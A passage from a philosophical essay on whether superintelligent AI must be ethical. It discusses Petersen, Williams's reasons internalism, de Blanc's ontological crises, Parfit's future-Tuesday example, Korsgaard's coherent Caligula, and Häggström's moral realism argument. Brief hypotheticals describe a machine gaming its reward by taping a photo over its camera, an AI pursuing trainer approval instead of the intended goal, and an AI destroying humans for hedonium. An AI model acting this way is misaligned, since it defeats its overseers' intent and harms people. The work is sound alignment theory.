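6. Those goals conflict, so it looks for the most coherent way to combine them. Petersen thinks that reasoning like this about all creatures' goals, in order to form one's own, plausibly is ethical reasoning.

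Petersen doesn't assume that coherence alone makes an agent good. He cites Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. The AI is supposed to differ from this Caligula because it knows where it came from and how loosely one agent is divided from another.

The fourth step is partly right. An AI that doesn't know what its makers meant by "paperclip" should find out what they wanted paperclips for. How it uses what it learns depends on its goal. If its goal is to do what the designers had in mind, it will learn that they didn't want anyone to die to make paperclips, and it will respect that limit. If its goal is to maximize paperclips, in the designers' sense of the word, it needs their other wishes only to work out what the word means. Once it knows that a paperclip must be able to hold paper, learning that they love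 their children won't clarify the word further. It can understand the designers' aims without adopting them, as a historian can study a tyrant's aims to understand his letters.

The fifth step relies on there being no sharp boundaries between agents. A woman may share many goals with her mother, fewer with her grandmother and very few with an ancestor a thousand years ago, and there may be no generation at which the goals stop being hers. It doesn't follow that she must give her ancestor's goals as much weight as her own. The AI could accept that the boundaries are blurred and still care less about goals that are further from its own.

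Even if the AI considers everyone's goals, the last step doesn't follow, because coherence doesn't determine how much weight each goal should get. An example in Petersen's later paper illustrates this. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between jobs at Columbia and Harvard, and Petersen invents scores for what Raiffa and his wife might have cared about.

| University | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
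|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

The Raiffas could hold either set of weights without contradicting themselves. An AI could likewise weigh everyone's goals equally, favour its designers, or count a person's goals only to the extent that they help produce paperclips. The last policy could be coherent, but nobody would call it ethical.

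Equal weights might not be enough either, because some people's goals are cruel. If most of a population wants to persecute a minority, a compromise that takes every goal into account might allow mild persecution. An ethical reasoner could instead give the wish to persecute no weight. Petersen compares his AI's reasoning to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they are consistent. But people who use that method start from moral judgements, including judgements that some goals deserve no support, whereas the AI starts only from facts about what various creatures want.

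Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also made an exception for an AI with an exactly defined goal, which has nothing to learn about what its goal is. By 2020 he was making a more modest proposal, that designers give an AI many simple goals, chosen so that trying to reconcile them leads it to a good complex one. For example, it might get some reward for smiles, laughter, reports of happiness, freedom from coercion and certain brain scan results. Faking all of these at once would be hard, so the AI might eventually theorize that happiness underlies them all and try to promote it.

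This proposal fits Williams's account better than the earlier argument does, because the AI reaches a good goal from starting motives that already point towards it. The difficulty is choosing those motives, which Petersen calls the recipe problem. He notes that we would probably get only one attempt with a superintelligence.

### Paperclips made of phlebotinum

Suppose an AI's goal is to make paperclips out of phlebotinum, a substance that doesn't exist. Williams's rule about motives and false beliefs applies differently depending on how the AI acquired the goal.

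The AI might have started out wanting strong paperclips, and come to want phlebotinum ones because it had read that phlebotinum was stronger than steel. Like the man in Williams's example who mistakes petrol for gin, it drops the new desire when it learns that its belief was false, and it goes back to steel.

But its designers might have believed in phlebotinum themselves and written the goal directly into its utility function. In that case, the AI's desire doesn't depend on its beliefs, so learning the truth won't remove it. The AI may go on wanting phlebotinum paperclips, as people go on wishing a dead friend would call. It would keep its final goal, but Williams's rule implies that it would have no reason to act on that goal, because nothing it can do would produce a phlebotinum paperclip.

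The goal is idle only if the AI is certain that phlebotinum doesn't exist. An actual machine might think there was one chance in a million that it did. If nothing else counted in its ranking of outcomes, the machine would devote all its resources to searching for phlebotinum, because even a tiny chance of success is better than none. Full information would end the search, but no real machine has it.

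People face a similar problem when they lose their religion. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* describes a believer whose goals suddenly seem obsolete, or even meaningless, after a loss of faith, and who has to rebuild them to fit a new view of the world. Under Williams's rule, a wish to obey God's commands gives such a person no reason to act if there is no God, but the rule doesn't specify what should replace that wish. Whether a woman who fed the poor because God commanded it keeps doing so depends on what else moves her. She might stop, or she might carry on because she has come to care about the people she feeds.

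De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies the same problem in machines. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it works. Suppose designers teach an AI classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it may no longer be able to tell which states of the world satisfy its goal.

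De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. If U scores the states of the old model and φ matches each new state with an old one, the agent can score a new state s by U(φ(s)). When a new state corresponds partly to several old ones, φ gives each of them a probability. De Blanc chooses the translation that lets each model best predict the other's behaviour while keeping their predictions about what the agent will observe as close as possible.

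De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand. It can move left or right and see whether it is at either end, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right-hand end. The best translation from ten runs of his program matched this, giving the right-hand end of the new corridor a score of 1 and every other place 0.

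He admits that another answer is just about plausible. The agent might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. In the old model, "the right-hand end" and "the fourth place from the left" were the same place, so the agent's goal didn't distinguish them. The discovery made a previously exact goal ambiguous.

The translation is also less tidy for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, de Blanc's figures would give the second place in the new corridor a score of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The agent would now mildly like a place it had never known existed. This result comes from the method, and an agent that used a different method could end up with a different goal without reasoning any worse.

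De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it requires too much computation for large ones. Some goals also have no good translation, which is a deeper problem. Nothing in the real world corresponds closely to phlebotinum or to a god that doesn't exist. A machine built to obey such a god might look for whatever most resembles one and choose the person who types its instructions.

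A designer could avoid the problem by defining the AI's goal in terms of what it perceives, as AIXI's designer did, because an agent's inputs stay the same kind of thing when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for it. Petersen gives the example of a machine rewarded for seeing large piles of paperclips, which tapes a photograph of such a pile over its camera.

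*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) observes that human beings survive such changes amazingly well, and suggests that their loose goals and loose sense of self help them. Williams's account gives a reason to think so, because a former believer still has friendships, habits and sympathies from which she can work out how to live. An AI whose only goal turns out to refer to nothing real has no motives left from which to choose a new one. It will get a new goal only if its designers included a rule for translating goals or if something changes it by accident.

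### An AI that wants to do what is right

The final case is an AI whose designers tell it to do what is right, without telling it what that is. Its motivational set contains a wish to do right. Suppose it discovers that breaking a promise merely for convenience is wrong. It can then reason from its wish to do right and this discovery to a motive to keep an inconvenient promise. This deliberative route is sound, so Williams could agree that the AI has an internal reason to keep the promise. Owen Wingrave's case is different because his family had no such motive in him to appeal to.

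This AI could also correct its makers' moral mistakes. If they saw nothing wrong with child labour, it might investigate and conclude that they were mistaken. An AI told to do what its makers believed to be right would have no reason to go beyond their beliefs, except where those beliefs conflicted.

The goal of doing what is right also seems to avoid the circularity of wanting only to do whatever one has reason to do, as long as what is right depends on something besides the AI's own motives, such as how its actions affect other people. The goal becomes circular again if the AI's designers define the right action as the one the AI has most reason to do.

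This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because the AI's final goal stays the same throughout its inquiry and only its beliefs about what the goal requires change. An equally intelligent AI that wanted to do whatever was wrong could make the same discoveries and use them to be cruel. If Williams was right, an AI with no interest in right or wrong would need some other motive to have a reason to act on what it learned.

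Designers would also have to make sure that the AI's goal was to do right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that call for the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some situation outside training. If all we know about a training process is that it produces a capable agent that does well in training, we can't rule out that the agent will pursue the wrong goal. "Do what is right" and "do what the trainers will approve of" could be such a pair, if the trainers never approve of anything wrong during training. An AI with the second goal would also investigate carefully what to do, but it would try to find out what its trainers will approve of rather than what is right.

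### If there is nothing to discover

Perhaps no action is right or wrong. The AI's wish to do right would then be like the wish for phlebotinum paperclips. Learning this might not remove the wish, but no action would help fulfil it, so it would give the AI no reason to do anything.

An AI that was unsure whether moral facts exist could go on behaving morally. If it has no other motive, every plan scores zero in the case where nothing is right or wrong, so it can ignore that case and act as though moral facts exist. This changes if it has even a weak interest in something else. Suppose it can either relieve some suffering, which is worth 100 points to it if there are moral facts and nothing otherwise, or make some paperclips, which are worth 10 points either way. If q is the probability it assigns to there being moral facts, it will relieve the suffering only if 100q is greater than 10, which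 means q must be above 0.1. If it became convinced that morality was an illusion, it would make the paperclips. Designers who wanted to prevent this could give the AI a second goal to follow in that case, such as doing what people would want, but they would have to choose that goal without relying on moral facts.

"Right" may also have several meanings that fit equally well. Suppose one always favours the greatest total welfare, another forbids killing an innocent person even to save five others, and nothing about the world or our use of the word makes one of them correct. The AI can't handle this as it handled the envelope, where p was the probability that the designers had written down one definition and not the other. Here there is no correct meaning for the AI to assign a probability to, so more evidence won't help.

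A similar doubt can arise about the AI's goal itself. Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. He is inclined to agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that there may be no definite answer to whether the frog was trying to catch a fly or just a small dark moving thing. If the frog could also smell and hear its prey, and moved to a new pond when it caught too many metal balls, we would have better reason to say it was after flies. A sophisticated AI's behaviour might likewise rule out many interpretations of its goal but could still leave more than one.

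The AI can act confidently where all the remaining interpretations agree, as they presumably do about torturing somebody for fun. Where they disagree, it needs a procedure. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to aligning AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, and one could apply it here by giving each interpretation a share of influence over what the AI does. But somebody still has to set the shares, and if the interpretations really do fit equally well, the AI can't discover the correct shares.

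Two AIs could therefore start with the same wish to do right, learn all the facts, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. As Bagley observes, sound reasoning from the same motives can lead to different conclusions. Each AI would have an internal reason for what it did, and neither could show the other a mistake in its reasoning.

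## Two coherent agents with strange goals

Making desires coherent could not change a machine that had only one desire, but most agents have many. Some philosophers think sound deliberation includes making an agent's desires fit together, and that this could remove an arbitrary or cruel goal even if the goal doesn't depend on a false belief. Two imaginary people have become test cases: a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

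### Agony on Tuesday or mild pain on Wednesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described a man who cares a great deal about whether his future experiences will be pleasant or painful, but is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Once a Tuesday arrives, he minds its pains as much as anybody would. Parfit ruled out the mistakes that might explain this indifference. The man knows how much a Tuesday operation will hurt, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar.

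Suppose that on Monday he has to book an operation. It will cause 90 units of pain if he has it on Tuesday, but only 10 if he has it on Wednesday. The table shows how much pain he counts when he compares the two.

| When he chooses | Operation on Tuesday | Operation on Wednesday | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 10 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday morning | 90 | 10 | Wednesday |

On Monday he books the operation for Tuesday, and he would do so even if having it on Wednesday would cause him only 1 unit of pain. By Tuesday morning the pain is no longer in the future, so he wants to put the operation off. If the surgeon offers him the following Tuesday for a fee that will cause him 1 unit of annoyance on Wednesday, he will prefer that to having the operation that day or the next. Unless he looks further ahead, he will make the same choice every week. After eleven weeks the fees will have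 been worse for him than a Wednesday operation, and he will still need the operation.

Parfit thought the man's preference was irrational in itself, whether or not it made his plans go wrong: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." Someone who chose the greater pain as a penance, or to toughen himself, might have a reason, but the fact that the pain will be on a Tuesday is not one.

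Parfit accepted odd desires as such. He thought nobody was irrational for loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, and he called Thomas Nagel's example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon an excellent whim. He objected to caring less about a pain merely because it falls on the far side of an arbitrary line. Another of his characters cares only half as much about anything more than a year away. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. A third character gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but doesn't help those a quarter of a mile further out.

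Parfit admitted that nobody is like this, but he thought the attitudes he imagined were cruder versions of common ones. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he compared the man in his Tuesday example to people who postpone an ordeal even though they know waiting will make it worse.

Williams's test may not support Parfit's verdict. The man has no false beliefs to correct. Picturing the operation in detail is more likely to give him a reason, since it usually makes people dread the pain. But Parfit described the man's indifference as a bare fact, and we can suppose that any dread disappears when he remembers the date. In that case, he has no internal reason on Monday to choose the milder pain, unless he wants to avoid trouble with his Tuesday self.

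One might reply that nobody who knew the facts and was thinking clearly would have such a preference. Parfit objected that if "thinking clearly" excludes the preference by definition, the people who make this reply have already decided which desires are irrational instead of relying on deliberation to find out. If they are making a prediction, it is hard to know whether it is true, and even a true prediction wouldn't be enough. If some desires are irrational in themselves, a complete theory of rationality should include that fact, even if no clear thinker would ever have them. Parfit preferred what he called the Critical Present-aim Theory, which bases most reasons on an agent's present desires but gives no weight to irrational ones.

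### Hortense and Indy

The philosopher Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argued that we should imagine such a person in much more detail before judging them, and she did so in two ways.

Street's first character is Hortense, whose story Petersen retells. Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and will cancel unless she prevents it. She might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will remember the plan and try to defeat it. Street concluded that Hortense is at war with herself.

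This war makes Hortense worry beforehand. If she faces the same choice of operations as Parfit's man, and arranging for the thugs causes her 3 units of worry on Monday, she will hire them to avoid 10 units of pain on Wednesday. If it causes her 12 units of worry, she will book the operation for Wednesday. Street pointed out that Hortense might likewise pay for the anaesthetic to avoid the fuss. She would then behave like an ordinary person, though for a different reason.

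Hortense's preferences change with the day of the week, so if coherence includes having stable preferences over time, she isn't coherent. She could make them stable either by starting to care about future Tuesdays or by ceasing to mind pain when Tuesday arrives. If she could edit her own mind on Monday, the second change would suit her better, because her Tuesday self would then go to the hospital willingly. Even on a Tuesday she minds only that day's pain, not the pain of later Tuesdays. Given her own desires, she would therefore rather become more thoroughly indifferent than acquire the ordinary attitude to pain.

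Street's second character, Indy, is already consistent. A strange evolutionary history has left him with a mind that changes every seven days. He still feels pain on Tuesdays, but it doesn't bother him, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He is happy to have a painful operation on a Tuesday, and he feels the same way before, during and after it. Indy is eccentric, but it's hard to say what mistake he is making.

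Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that Indy isn't an example of the attitude Parfit described. If pain caused us no distress on Tuesdays, we too would be sensible to book our operations for Tuesdays. Indy may be responding to a difference in how the pain feels, not to the date. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded being in pain.

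Richard Chappell therefore proposes a third reading. This man's mind works the same way every day, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he mistakenly thinks that a Tuesday is a Wednesday, pain feels as agonizing to him as it would on any other day. We then offer him two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

- intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine making him believe it is Wednesday if necessary;
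- moderate suffering on Wednesday.

A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the first. Richard Chappell thinks Indy's choice poses a dilemma for Street. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he is no more reasonable than Parfit's man.

This is a good argument against using Indy to defend Parfit's man, but it doesn't identify an error in the third man's reasoning. Richard Chappell calls the third man's attitude irrational, but he relies on an intuition that Street could reject. The third man's preferences don't change from day to day, so they don't conflict over time. While he is in the machine, he wants the pain to stop, but only because he falsely believes that it is Wednesday. Williams holds that a desire that depends on a false belief gives no reason to act, so this one gives him no reason to stop the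 pain. Correcting his beliefs would remove his ordinary human reaction to pain and leave his indifference in place.

### Can an irrational agent be superintelligent?

Bostrom used Parfit's example to explain why his orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. Parfit's man might lack a sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality requires and still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's narrow sense. Bostrom therefore didn't need to decide whether Parfit was right, because a superintelligence could have a final goal even if that goal were irrational.

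Petersen considers using the example against Bostrom. If a final goal can be irrational, perhaps making paperclips at the expense of conscious beings is irrational too, and a superintelligence would not have that goal. He thinks Bostrom's answer depends on a sharp line between final goals and means, which blurs when a goal is vague. But a preference for agony on Tuesday over mild pain on any other day is quite definite, so this objection is weak here.

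Petersen's other, more interesting objection is that Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week, whereas Bostrom expected intelligent agents to preserve theirs. By Bostrom's standards, then, she is bad at pursuing her ends, so she can't be an example of great intelligence combined with an irrational goal.

This is a fair objection to Hortense, but she could meet Bostrom's standard by becoming consistently indifferent. Petersen accepts that Indy is coherent and explains that Indy really wants to avoid distress, which he does every day of the week. The third man is just as stable, but this explanation doesn't fit him. A designer could give an AI a similar goal by telling it to minimize the total pain people feel on every day except Tuesday. The AI would have the same goal on Tuesday as on Monday, so it would have no reason to work against its future self. Bostrom's answer therefore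 still holds, whether or not the AI's goal is irrational.

### A coherent Caligula

Parfit's man mainly harms himself. Allan Gibbard's Caligula, whom Petersen mentions briefly, is a thoroughly coherent person who aims to maximize suffering. The real Caligula, like a real bank robber, presumably had social motives that gave him some reason to behave better. Gibbard's argument requires a Caligula who has no such motives, or whose desire to maximize suffering always outweighs them.

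Making Caligula's desires coherent would correct some of his faults. Parfit thought it irrational to prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Suppose Caligula prefers starting a famine to starting a plague, a plague to a war, and a war to a famine. Whichever he chooses, there is something else he would rather do. He could fix this by working out which would cause the most suffering, and he would then be a more effective tyrant.

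Caligula also avoids drawing an arbitrary line, which is the fault Parfit found in the man who ignores future Tuesdays. He wants people to suffer on every day of the week, however far away they live. Parfit wrote that a complete lack of concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational.

Caligula wants other people to suffer, which goes beyond being unconcerned about them. Parfit also held that it is irrational to desire something that is worth avoiding. If other people's suffering is worth avoiding no matter who is choosing, then Caligula's desire is irrational. But this conclusion depends on a judgement about suffering that Caligula doesn't share, and making his desires more coherent won't lead him to make it. In 1984, Parfit left open whether rationality requires everyone to care about morality and other people's needs.

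### From one's own agency to everyone's

Gibbard invented his Caligula in reply to Christine Korsgaard, who argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must value humanity. Her earlier paper on scepticism about practical reason had left open which principles bind every rational agent, and here she tried to derive one. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, calls this a transcendental argument, which is an argument that something must be true because something else that we can't deny depends on it. In outline, it runs as follows:

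1. Reflective agents can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They need reasons in order to act at all.
2. They decide what counts as a reason in the light of a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being a mother, a teacher or an emperor.
3. People can give up particular identities, but someone who had none would have no reasons for anything.
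4. They need some identity because they are reflective agents, which is what Korsgaard means by their humanity. Anyone who treats a particular identity as a source of reasons must therefore also value their own humanity.
5. Reasons are public. Korsgaard compares them to meanings, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. If my humanity is a source of reasons for me, it is also a source of reasons for you, and yours is for me.
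6. Anyone who values anything is therefore committed to valuing everyone's humanity.

If Korsgaard's argument works, Caligula is inconsistent. He treats his own humanity as a source of reasons but refuses to treat anyone else's that way, and he would see the mistake if he reasoned better. Alan Gewirth's argument had a similar aim, but it started from what agents need rather than from what they must value.

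Caligula can accept the first three steps. He reflects on his cruel impulses and endorses them, and his practical identity is being the scourge of Rome. At the fourth step, he might agree that his agency is valuable, but only because he needs it to torture people. Korsgaard's argument requires him to value it as the source of all his reasons, not just as a tool.

Even if he does, the fifth step is doubtful. Caligula can understand his victims' reasons, since a skilled torturer has to know what a prisoner wants and fears. Caligula can see that the prisoner's pain gives the prisoner a reason to escape, and still deny that it gives Caligula a reason to open the door. Wittgenstein's argument may show that other people must be able to understand a person's reasons, but it doesn't follow that those people must act on them.

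Gibbard objects that consistency alone doesn't make anyone moral. A completely consistent Caligula seems possible, so Korsgaard's defenders have to find a contradiction in his attitudes, not just describe how horrible those attitudes are.

Street objects to the fourth step. To reach it, Korsgaard has people set aside all their particular identities and ask why they should have any identity at all. Street replies that once they have set aside everything they value, they have no standard left for judging an answer. If they keep some of their values, they can answer the question, but Caligula and a kind person will each answer it by appealing to their own values.

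Street and Korsgaard are both constructivists, who hold roughly that truths about reasons depend on what follows from the point of view of someone who already values things. The term entered moral theory with lectures that John Rawls published in 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*. Korsgaard thinks that morality follows from the point of view of every agent, while Street denies that it follows merely from making judgements about reasons. One possible ground for such judgements, as the philosopher Walden describes the dispute, is practical reason as such, a generic faculty that all agents share. For Street, the ground is whatever the particular agent happens to value.

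Street therefore has to accept that a fully coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, although the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him.

In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel reports a general view that philosophers in Korsgaard's tradition have failed to derive morality from an uncontroversial account of agency. He thinks this was never the right aim, and that they should instead explain why moral requirements have a grip on us. This may be a better project, but explaining why morality grips most people would not show that it must grip Caligula.

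### Would fully rational agents agree?

Michael Smith took another approach, which Hills sets out in detail. He accepted much of Williams's account but thought it left out an important part of deliberation, which is making our desires systematically justifiable. To do this, a person looks for general desires that unify particular ones, and tends to drop any desire that doesn't fit. Smith claimed that all fully rational creatures who did this would have the same desires about what to do in any circumstances.

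Smith's method looks promising for the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He already wants to avoid pain on the other six days, and a general desire to avoid pain would cover all seven. Nothing supports the exception for Tuesdays, so he has grounds to give it up. He could also unify his desires by no longer caring about future pain at all, but he would have to give up much more of what he now cares about.

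The same method doesn't make Caligula kinder. Suppose he enjoys watching gladiators get hurt, wants a famine in Egypt, and hopes that his rivals' illnesses are painful. He can unify these desires under a general desire for more suffering, and he will then want earthquakes in provinces he had never thought about. If he loves his sister Drusilla and wants to spare her, that desire is the exception. A kind woman who wants to feed her neighbour and nurse her sick brother could instead arrive at a general desire for less suffering. Her desires and Caligula's would be equally unified but directly opposed.

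Caligula and the kind woman illustrate Joyce's reply to Smith that people's final desires depend on their initial ones. Lillehammer notes that Smith has everyone follow the same process with all the relevant facts. Any disagreement that remains at the end can only come from differences in people's initial states of mind, including their desires.

That remark doesn't refute Smith, because strict enough requirements on deliberation might lead everyone to the same result despite those initial differences. Lillehammer credits Korsgaard with this point. The example of Caligula and the kind woman suggests that unity alone isn't a strict enough requirement.

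Smith did ask for more than unity. He thought that making one's desires as coherent as possible includes looking for a set that other rational creatures would also arrive at. By this standard, Caligula and the kind woman both have more revising to do, since each rejects the other's desires. But the standard doesn't specify which desires they should agree on. He could give up his cruelty, she could give up her kindness, or they could both become indifferent to suffering. Smith needs an argument that rational creatures would settle on her aims rather than his.

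He could say that rational creatures desire alike by definition, and some remarks Hills quotes suggest he meant something like this. But this faces the same dilemma Parfit posed about thinking clearly. If agreement is part of the definition of being rational, we still don't know whether Caligula could become rational by thinking. Lillehammer makes the related point that Smith's claim is interesting only if we can imagine people deliberating in this way and failing to agree.

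Hills doubts that rationality requires people to unify their desires. He describes a man with five dollars who would like to give five dollars to the Red Cross and five to the March of Dimes. The man can't do both, but he needn't give up either desire. Contradictory beliefs are different, because at least one must be false.

Hills also thinks that generalizing is optional. Someone who likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas doesn't have to like all dogs, and may find that he dislikes Scottish terriers. Similarly, people who had seen only white swans could have refused to conclude that all swans were white, and they would have been right. Hills concludes that a rational person can have any number of unconnected desires as long as they have some way to settle conflicts between the desires.

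This is convincing about dogs but less so about Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Scottish terriers differ from poodles in ways that somebody might reasonably dislike, but the pains in Parfit's example need not differ in any way that matters except how bad they are, and the man prefers the worse one. Hills could answer that people don't need a reason for their basic preferences, but Parfit denied this. Even if Parfit was right, Caligula's desires would remain a problem for Smith, because they are already unified.

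### What sound deliberation includes

The answer for each agent depends on what we require of deliberation. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those above it, while the two agents' initial desires stay the same.

| Requirement | Man indifferent to future Tuesdays | Caligula |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs and vivid imagination | Stays indifferent, if imagining the pain doesn't move him | Keeps his aim |
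| Stable preferences over time | Has to change, but could stop minding pain on Tuesdays altogether | Keeps his aim |
| Desires unified under general ones | Probably starts caring about Tuesdays | Keeps his aim and may extend it |
| No desire for what is worth avoiding | Gives up his preference for the worse pain | Gives up his aim, if other people's suffering is worth avoiding |

No philosopher in this dispute defends all these requirements. Lillehammer points out that Williams required imagination but not coherence, while Smith required coherence and dropped imagination. The same person could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

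People who think that deliberation would change Caligula need to identify a requirement that he doesn't already meet and show that it belongs to sound deliberation and isn't just a moral demand under another name. Korsgaard's argument has the right form, because it starts from something that Caligula is supposed to accept already. The requirement in the last row of the table would change him, but he has no evident motive to accept it.

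People who think that Caligula could deliberate perfectly and stay cruel have to explain why they count some things as requirements of good deliberation and not others. Williams could say that anyone who deliberates wants true beliefs but need not want unified desires. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the requirements should depend on what deliberators want.

Lillehammer argues that the standard for sound deliberation can't simply be whatever each agent prefers. An agent might adopt the principle of acting only on false beliefs, but couldn't follow it, because that would require true beliefs about which of its beliefs were false. The standard also can't be whatever helps agents get what they now want, because they might get it through a mistake in reasoning, and because this definition would return us to the simple theory that Williams rejected. Internalists therefore need a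 standard that doesn't depend on the agent's desires, and they must explain why it includes consistency but not kindness.

Petersen quotes a later paper in which Smith discussed Parfit's example and concluded that there isn't a clear distinction between principles about the form of our desires and principles about their content. For example, the principle that we should care equally about pains that differ only in their date looks like a formal rule against arbitrary exceptions, but it also assumes that dates don't matter, which is a view about what is worth caring about. If this distinction is unclear, Williams's followers can't reject a proposed requirement of reason just because it concerns content. But their opponents still have to argue for each requirement they want to add.

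More facts about the two agents wouldn't end the disagreement. Suppose these philosophers had a complete description of Caligula's mind, including what he would want after studying history, unifying his desires, or spending ten years in therapy. They could agree on every prediction, for example that studying history would leave him as cruel as ever and that therapy would make him kind. They would still disagree about whether the therapy had corrected a mistake in his reasoning or just given him different desires.

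Caligula might not change even if he came to agree with Parfit. In the interview with Cogito, Parfit denied that believing we have a reason must motivate us, and he allowed that we might be stuck with attitudes we know to be irrational. For example, he sometimes wanted to kick his car, although he thought it plainly irrational to be angry with an object. He found that refusing to endorse his anger helped him overcome it, but he already wanted to overcome it.

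## A superintelligence that knows what is right

Suppose that some actions are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and that turning people into paperclips is one. A superintelligence would be better than the best human minds in practically every field, so it would presumably be better at ethics too and would know that turning people into paperclips is wrong. An AI whose goal was to do what is right would use this knowledge to choose its actions, but it is less clear how it would affect an AI whose goal was to make paperclips.

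### From moral truth to moral action

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who helped write the paper on AIs that modify their own utility functions, has asked whether moral knowledge would change the machine's goal. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treated moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, as one of four possible weaknesses in Bostrom's account of what AIs will want. He set out what this challenge requires in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021):

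1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would give up its goal, unless filling the world with paperclips happened to be right.

Häggström calls the first three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts they are all true but doesn't rule it out. If they were, he remarks, the universe would be beautifully benign, with laws guaranteeing that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would work for the good.

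A superintelligence that did what is right might not be good for us. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if the right thing to do were to maximize pleasure. An AI would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the AI would kill us. Bostrom suggested that we keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion or so galaxies, but we could impose this compromise only on an AI whose values we could choose.

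The third claim is a strong form of moral judgement internalism. This view is easy to confuse with reasons internalism because philosophers often call both "internalism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*, Stephen Darwall coined the terms "judgment internalism" and "existence internalism" to separate two such views. Sawyer (2014) also distinguishes the debate about moral judgements and motivation from the debate about reasons and the motivational set in *Minds and Morals*.

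A person can accept moral judgement internalism without reasons internalism, or the reverse, as Williams's example of the nasty husband shows. Someone who accepts only moral judgement internalism may think that the husband has a reason to be nice regardless of what he wants, and that he would feel some pull towards being nice if he sincerely judged that he ought to be. Someone who accepts only reasons internalism may think that he could sincerely judge his behaviour to be wrong, feel no pull to change it, and have no reason to change it.

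Many specialists accept at least part of what Häggström's argument needs. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey put 100 questions to philosophers around the world, and 1,785 took part (Bourget and Chalmers, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*). Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports the answers of the metaethicists, who study the nature of morality. Among them, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 25.88% favoured anti-realism, and 11.40% gave another answer. On moral judgement, 41.18% favoured internalism, 44.80% favoured externalism, and 16.74% gave another answer. Philosophers as a whole were about as evenly divided on moral judgement, with 41.01% of 1,429 respondents favouring internalism and 39.33% externalism (PhilPapers, *Moral motivation*).

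The argument works only if moral realism and internalism about moral motivation are both true. If the same metaethicists answered both questions, between 7% and 41% of them hold both views. The figure would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung points out that realists are more likely than non-realists to be externalists, so it is probably lower. The survey also had no question about how strong the connection between judgement and motivation is, and many internalists accept only a weak one.

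### An ethics expert who doesn't care

Everyday experience supports a weak connection between moral judgement and motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) starts by observing that our moral judgements typically motivate us, at least to some degree. Many internalists therefore claim only that a moral judgement will motivate a person who is psychologically normal, or practically rational. A paperclip maximizer may be neither, and even if it felt some moral motivation, its desire for paperclips might be stronger.

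Dung grants his opponents a stronger view, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The usual counterexample is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. She might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but feels no inclination to follow it herself.

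Strong internalists usually grant that such a professor could exist, but deny that she makes sincere moral judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so that by "wrong" she means roughly "what people call wrong". Others hold that she isn't fully competent with moral words. On either account, her judgements don't count as moral judgements because they don't motivate her, however intelligent she is.

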